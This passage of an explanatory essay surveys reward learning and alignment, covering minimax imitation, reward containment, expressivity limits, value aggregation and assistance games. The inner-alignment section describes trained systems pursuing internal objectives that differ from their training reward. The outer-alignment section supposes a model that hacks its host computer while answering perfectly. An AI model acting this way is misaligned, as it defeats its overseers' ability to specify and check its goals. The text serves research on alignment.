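Suppose Left is closed and C contains every reward between 0 and 1 that is consistent with an expert who always went Left. A driver who always goes Middle could have a regret of 1, under the reward (1, 0, 1), and so could a driver who always goes Right, under (1, 1, 0). Tossing a coin to choose between Middle and Right limits the regret to 0.5 under every candidate, which is the best possible guarantee. A driver who knew that Middle was good would have avoided the loss.

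Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, apply this idea to imitation learning. Their candidates are all the rewards under which the demonstrations score well enough, by a threshold that the user chooses. They call the policy being trained the protagonist. A second policy, the antagonist, tries to do as well as possible under the current reward, so its lead over the protagonist estimates the protagonist's regret. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

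1. Collect trajectories from both policies.
2. Train the antagonist on the current reward.
3. Train the protagonist on the same reward, using both policies' trajectories.
4. Change the reward to increase the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if the demonstrations score below the threshold.

In a small example, the agent must visit two particular states within five steps, each with a probability of at least one half. To do so, it has to choose one of its two possible first actions between 50% and about 70% of the time. The candidate rewards are mixtures of a reward for the first state and a reward for the second. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning selects a reward for the first state alone, and the optimal policy for that reward reaches the second state less than a quarter of the time. With a loose enough threshold, the minimax policy randomises its first action within the required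 range and completes the task.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the minimax policy is acceptable for the task under two main conditions. First, the candidates must include rewards that fit the task and clearly separate good policies from bad ones. Second, some policy close to the demonstrations must have low regret under every candidate, including the misleading ones. A user can't verify these conditions without knowing the task's true objective. In practice, the user has to tune the threshold that determines which rewards count as candidates. A threshold that is too strict may exclude the true reward, while one that is too loose may leave no policy that does well under all the candidates.

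The paper's most relevant experiment tested transfer between simulated mazes. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, and the obstacles move in every episode. Agents learned from ten expert demonstrations recorded in a simple maze but trained in three different mazes, two with more obstacles and one divided into four rooms. The paper's method outperformed three standard imitation methods, GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn. When the demonstrations and training used the same maze, it also learned faster than GAIL and VAIL, and it still outperformed VAIL when both had only one demonstration.

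The gains were smaller in tests on simulated robots, which did not involve a new environment. With fixed datasets, adding the method to an existing algorithm, RECOIL, raised the score from 81 to 93 on one robot and by 4 to 8 points on two others, but did not raise it on the fourth.

The worst-case guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, because a neural network searches for the worst reward and may not find it. The method also produces a policy rather than a reusable reward, so the user has to keep the demonstrations and retrain for each new environment.

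## What recovery says about alignment with human values

Suppose a learner has achieved containment, so every policy optimal under R̂ is also optimal under R*. To conclude that a system trained on R̂ is aligned with human values, we need four more assumptions:

- The expert's behaviour reveals what the expert values, and not just what the expert does.
- A reward function can express those values.
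- The people whom the system serves share them.
- The trained system follows a policy that is optimal under R̂.

Each of these can fail while containment holds.

### The case for containment

Brown and colleagues start from one of the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that researchers drew up in 2017. Under this principle, people should be able to be sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems will align with human values. They point out that most alignment research tries to bring a system closer to a person's values but provides no way to check whether it has succeeded. Containment gives a definite criterion for success, and a tester who knows both rewards can check it in a finite, known environment.

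Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a very similar condition for machine learning, where training searches for a model with a low score on a loss function. He calls a loss function **outer aligned at optimum** if all models that perform optimally on it are at least trying to do what we want. Replacing the loss with R̂, the models with policies, and "trying to do what we want" with "optimal under R*" gives containment. A reward of zero fails both conditions.

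Hubinger argues that the optimum matters, even though training rarely reaches it, because optimisers get stronger over time. If the best models under a loss function are good ones, stronger optimisation can't eventually lead to a bad optimum. Training can still produce a bad policy before it reaches the optimum, as it did for the cleaning robot whose reward had the right optimal policy but ranked shuttling back and forth above waiting.

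A model that tries to help but makes an honest mistake can satisfy Hubinger's condition, while containment requires the policy to be optimal. In other cases, Hubinger's condition can be much harder to meet. A model could give perfect answers while hacking the computer it runs on, and a loss function that scores only the answers would rate it as highly as a harmless model. On a strict reading, almost no loss function would then qualify. The discussion of *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, a post about the definition, includes a dispute over whether the definition makes outer alignment too hard to achieve. Containment avoids this difficulty only because a policy in a Markov decision process consists only of the listed actions, so containment provides no protection against side effects that the environment leaves out.

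### When the expert makes mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a simplified version of the learner's task in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate reward from irrationality supports this view.

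Christiano is most concerned with systems meant to outperform people. A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate that person. To do better, the system has to separate the person's mistakes from the rest of their behaviour, so its success depends on how it models those mistakes. Ordinary training can't supply this model, because it rewards accurate predictions, and a system can predict a choice without knowing whether the choice was a mistake.

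Suppose a city planner keeps widening roads because she wrongly believes that this will shorten journeys. A learner that assumes she understands traffic will infer that she likes wide roads. If R* rewards shorter journeys, which are what she wants, containment fails. Containment may hold if R* is instead defined as a reward that makes her behaviour optimal, but a system trained on R̂ will then go on widening roads. We can therefore draw conclusions about her values from a proof of containment only if the behaviour model correctly separates her aims from her false beliefs.

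One reply is that many tasks don't require such a model. Christiano accepts that in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational for a simple model of their errors to work. He doubts that a simple model will work for designing a city or running a company.

Another partial reply is the robustness theorem for Boltzmann-rational experts. If the expert usually acts optimally, the trained policy can outperform the expert by avoiding occasional lapses. But it can't correct a mistake that the planner makes every time.

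### Values that no reward expresses

A person may also have clear and consistent standards that don't match the optimal policies of any reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state.

Suppose a robot looks after some plants. Each morning and each evening it can water them or rest, and the plants need water exactly once a day.

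| Morning | Evening | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| water | rest | healthy plants |
| rest | water | healthy plants |
| water | water | plants drown |
| rest | rest | plants dry out |

If the state records only whether it is morning or evening, the return is a morning part plus an evening part. The returns of the four policies therefore satisfy

J(water, rest) + J(rest, water) = J(water, water) + J(rest, rest).

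If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, the two bad policies on the right side of the equation must have it too, so no reward can make only the acceptable policies optimal. No reward can even rank both acceptable policies above both bad ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which sets of policies a reward can express, using the strict sense of "optimal". A set is OPT(R) for some reward R if and only if it consists of all the policies that use only allowed actions, where each state has at least one allowed action. One such reward gives 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others. The plants example doesn't fit this pattern because whether the robot should water in the evening depends on what it does in the morning.

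Abel and colleagues give another example, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) replies that two such policies lead to the same outcomes, so a person should be indifferent between them. The strict sense of "optimal" also removes this problem, because a reward can specify the right action in an unreached state.

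For the plant example, the best reply is that containment is a weaker requirement than equality. A reward of 1 for watering in the morning and resting in the evening, and 0 for anything else, has a single optimal policy, and that policy is acceptable. The same construction works whenever at least one acceptable policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

A learner might not find this reward, though. Suppose it watches a gardener who waters in the morning on some days and in the evening on others. It sees the gardener both water and not water at each time of day. A reward in the relative interior of the feasible set therefore makes all four policies optimal, so the robot may never water the plants. The interior-point guarantee doesn't apply, because no reward that depends only on the time of day represents what the gardener wants.

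The remedy is to record in the state whether the robot has already watered the plants that day. A reward can then express the rule that in the evening the robot should rest if it has watered them and water them if it hasn't. Recording the entire history would cover every case of this kind, but Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible histories grows too quickly for this to be practical. The designer therefore has to know which facts about the past matter.

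Designers who can list the acceptable policies can test whether any reward expresses them. Abel and colleagues give a linear programme for finding a reward under which all the acceptable policies have equal returns and beat every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them by a single action. It either finds such a reward or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. They tried it on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and failures became more common when the policies in a set differed more from each other. Real standards aren't random, so we can't infer from these results how often human values would fail the test.

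Abel and colleagues also prove that a standard can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer would then need more than one reward, even if the person's standard never changed.

### When people disagree

The setting so far has one expert with one true reward. A system that serves a whole society has to learn from many people, who may want different things.

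*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes that each human teacher acts optimally for their own reward, whose feature weights are a set of weights common to all teachers plus random noise. The motivation comes from John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. People who share a grammar still make errors when they speak, and people who share moral rules may likewise apply them imperfectly.

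Their first result concerns algorithms that match the teachers' average feature totals, such as apprenticeship learning and maximum entropy. With enough teachers, the resulting policy does about as well under the common reward as copying a randomly chosen teacher. With 10 features and γ = 0.9, their formula gives about 266,000 teachers for an accuracy of 1 unit of return with 95% confidence.

Copying a random teacher can be far from optimal, and more teachers don't always help. Suppose a town must choose among three designs for a park. One is fairly good for both quiet and play, another is excellent for quiet but slightly bad for play, and the third is the reverse. If the common reward values quiet and play equally, the balanced design is best. But a teacher whose noise favours quiet may choose the second design, and one whose noise favours play may choose the third. The numbers can be set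 so that exactly a third of the teachers choose each design. Noothigattu and colleagues add two more features and construct a different common reward that makes another design best but produces the same three-way split. Even with infinitely many teachers, no algorithm can determine which common reward is the true one, so none can guarantee containment here.

They also have a more encouraging result for one-off choices like this one. If the learner knows how the noise is distributed and the data determine the best option, it can find that option even when few teachers choose it. In simulations with 500 teachers, their algorithm nearly always succeeded in cases where picking the most popular option failed. It failed mainly when teachers hardly ever chose the best option or the noise was very large.

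All of this assumes that a common reward exists. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) allows people to have different priorities. Its reward is a vector with one entry for each value. Everyone agrees on how well an action serves each value, but each person weights the values differently. The method learns both the reward vector and the weights, and the researchers tested it on simulated firefighting and on route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's. The weights were harder to learn in the road network because the values were correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, for example, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices which of the two matters more.

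If each person has a separate reward, containment has to be checked for each person. The system still has to choose one policy, and a single reward can combine people's interests only through a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate prove that if a ranking of policies depends only on each person's return, and some reward reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the people's rewards reproduces it too. They compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a similar sum for society's preferences.

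This excludes some widely held ideas of fairness. Suppose Carla gets 1 if the shared car goes Left and 0 if it goes Right, and Dan gets the opposite. Under a rule that maximises the lower of their two expected returns, the driver should toss a coin, which gives each of them 0.5. No reward has the coin toss as its only optimal policy, because whenever tossing is optimal, so are always going Left and always going Right. Containment is therefore impossible under this rule. If the trips repeat, the designer can record whose turn it is and reward taking turns. For a single trip, the designer must either accept a weighted sum or use a method that doesn't reduce the problem to one reward.

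### When the system doesn't pursue its training reward

Even a perfect reward may not determine what a trained system pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguishes what training optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explains how the two can differ. A model that searches through possible plans has to select among them by some criterion, which acts as its objective. **Inner alignment** is the problem of ensuring that this objective matches the training objective.

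The difficulty resembles the one in inverse reinforcement learning, because many objectives are consistent with a system's good behaviour in training. A driver that always goes Left after training on the reward (5, 5, 2) could have the internal objective (1, 0, 0.5). If Left closed, that driver would go Right.

This doesn't matter in the training environment if the policy is optimal under R̂ in every state, because containment then guarantees that it is also optimal under R*, however it was produced. The problem also doesn't arise for a planner that computes an optimal policy directly from R̂, but it does for neural networks, which may behave badly in states that training rarely covered or after the environment changes. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot is rational under the reward they test. For a neural network, passing their test is evidence about the reward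 but not about the network's behaviour.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Alex Turner objects to the whole approach. A 2023 summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) describes the approach as capturing what we want in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. He compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes the finished product but doesn't have to resemble it. He also points out that people don't simply pursue their brains' reward signals, and he regards human values as a product of that mismatch.

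If Turner is right, a reward that does not satisfy containment could still train a good system, which weakens the case for requiring every training signal to satisfy it. The argument is weaker where a planner will optimise R̂ thoroughly, because the system's behaviour then depends directly on which policies are optimal under R̂.

### Staying uncertain about the reward

The methods so far learn a reward and then optimise it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes that the robot stay uncertain about the reward while it works with the human. The paper defines a game, now often called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). This reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with a probability distribution over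 θ and updates it as the human acts.

The robot's goal is to maximise the human's reward, not to adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it should help them get coffee rather than want coffee itself.

If the robot will learn nothing more, its best policy maximises the average reward under its current beliefs. When those beliefs cover the whole feasible set, this average is also an interior reward, so it has the same containment guarantee. Uncertainty is more useful when the robot can still learn, because the robot then has a reason to ask questions and the human has a reason to teach.

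Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of teaching in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the expert instead makes one of each item, those two are worth 1, but the robot infers that the items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The expert's items are worth 0.02 less, and the robot's are worth 4.1 more. For θ below one half, teaching the robot this way is worthwhile when the robot's gain, 90θ − 40, is at least the expert's loss, 1 − 2θ. This holds when θ is at least 41/92, or about 0.446.

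A person who knows that a robot is learning may give demonstrations that aren't optimal on their own, which violates the usual assumption that experts act optimally. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 random rewards, demonstrations designed to teach led to lower regret than expert ones. The experts went straight to the best location and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrations included visits to other good locations.

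The main drawback is the computation required, because the robot has to plan for what it might learn as well as for what might happen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. This is much easier than a general game of this type but can still be very hard to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes such planning as still intractable while a robot is running, and gives an exact solution for a class of problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Their guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable value, and the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share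 unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Approximate methods can do well in practice. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without being told the design. The task had more than 10^400 possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Their algorithm uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward, then searches over possible plans. The table compares how well it and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, assisted a simulated person.

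| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant learned from corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it lowered the rest of the walls.

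Minecraft is a favourable case because the researchers could use a dataset of houses to learn what people might want. Nobody has a comparable dataset of human values. If the robot's initial beliefs exclude the true reward, it cannot learn that reward from any amount of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that θ never changes, and their optimal solution requires the two players to coordinate their strategies in advance.

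Christiano's objection applies here too, because the robot needs a model of how people's values lead to their actions. If the model leaves out the planner's false belief about traffic, watching her widen more roads will make the robot increasingly confident that she likes wide roads, until it eventually has no reason to ask. PAGAR, which trains a policy against the worst of many candidate rewards, likewise depends on the true reward being among the candidates.

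Brown and colleagues add that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning provides no way to check whether the robot has become aligned. But a user can freeze the robot's beliefs, compute the average reward under them and test it like any other learned reward. The result applies only to those beliefs, so the user would have to repeat the test as the robot learns.
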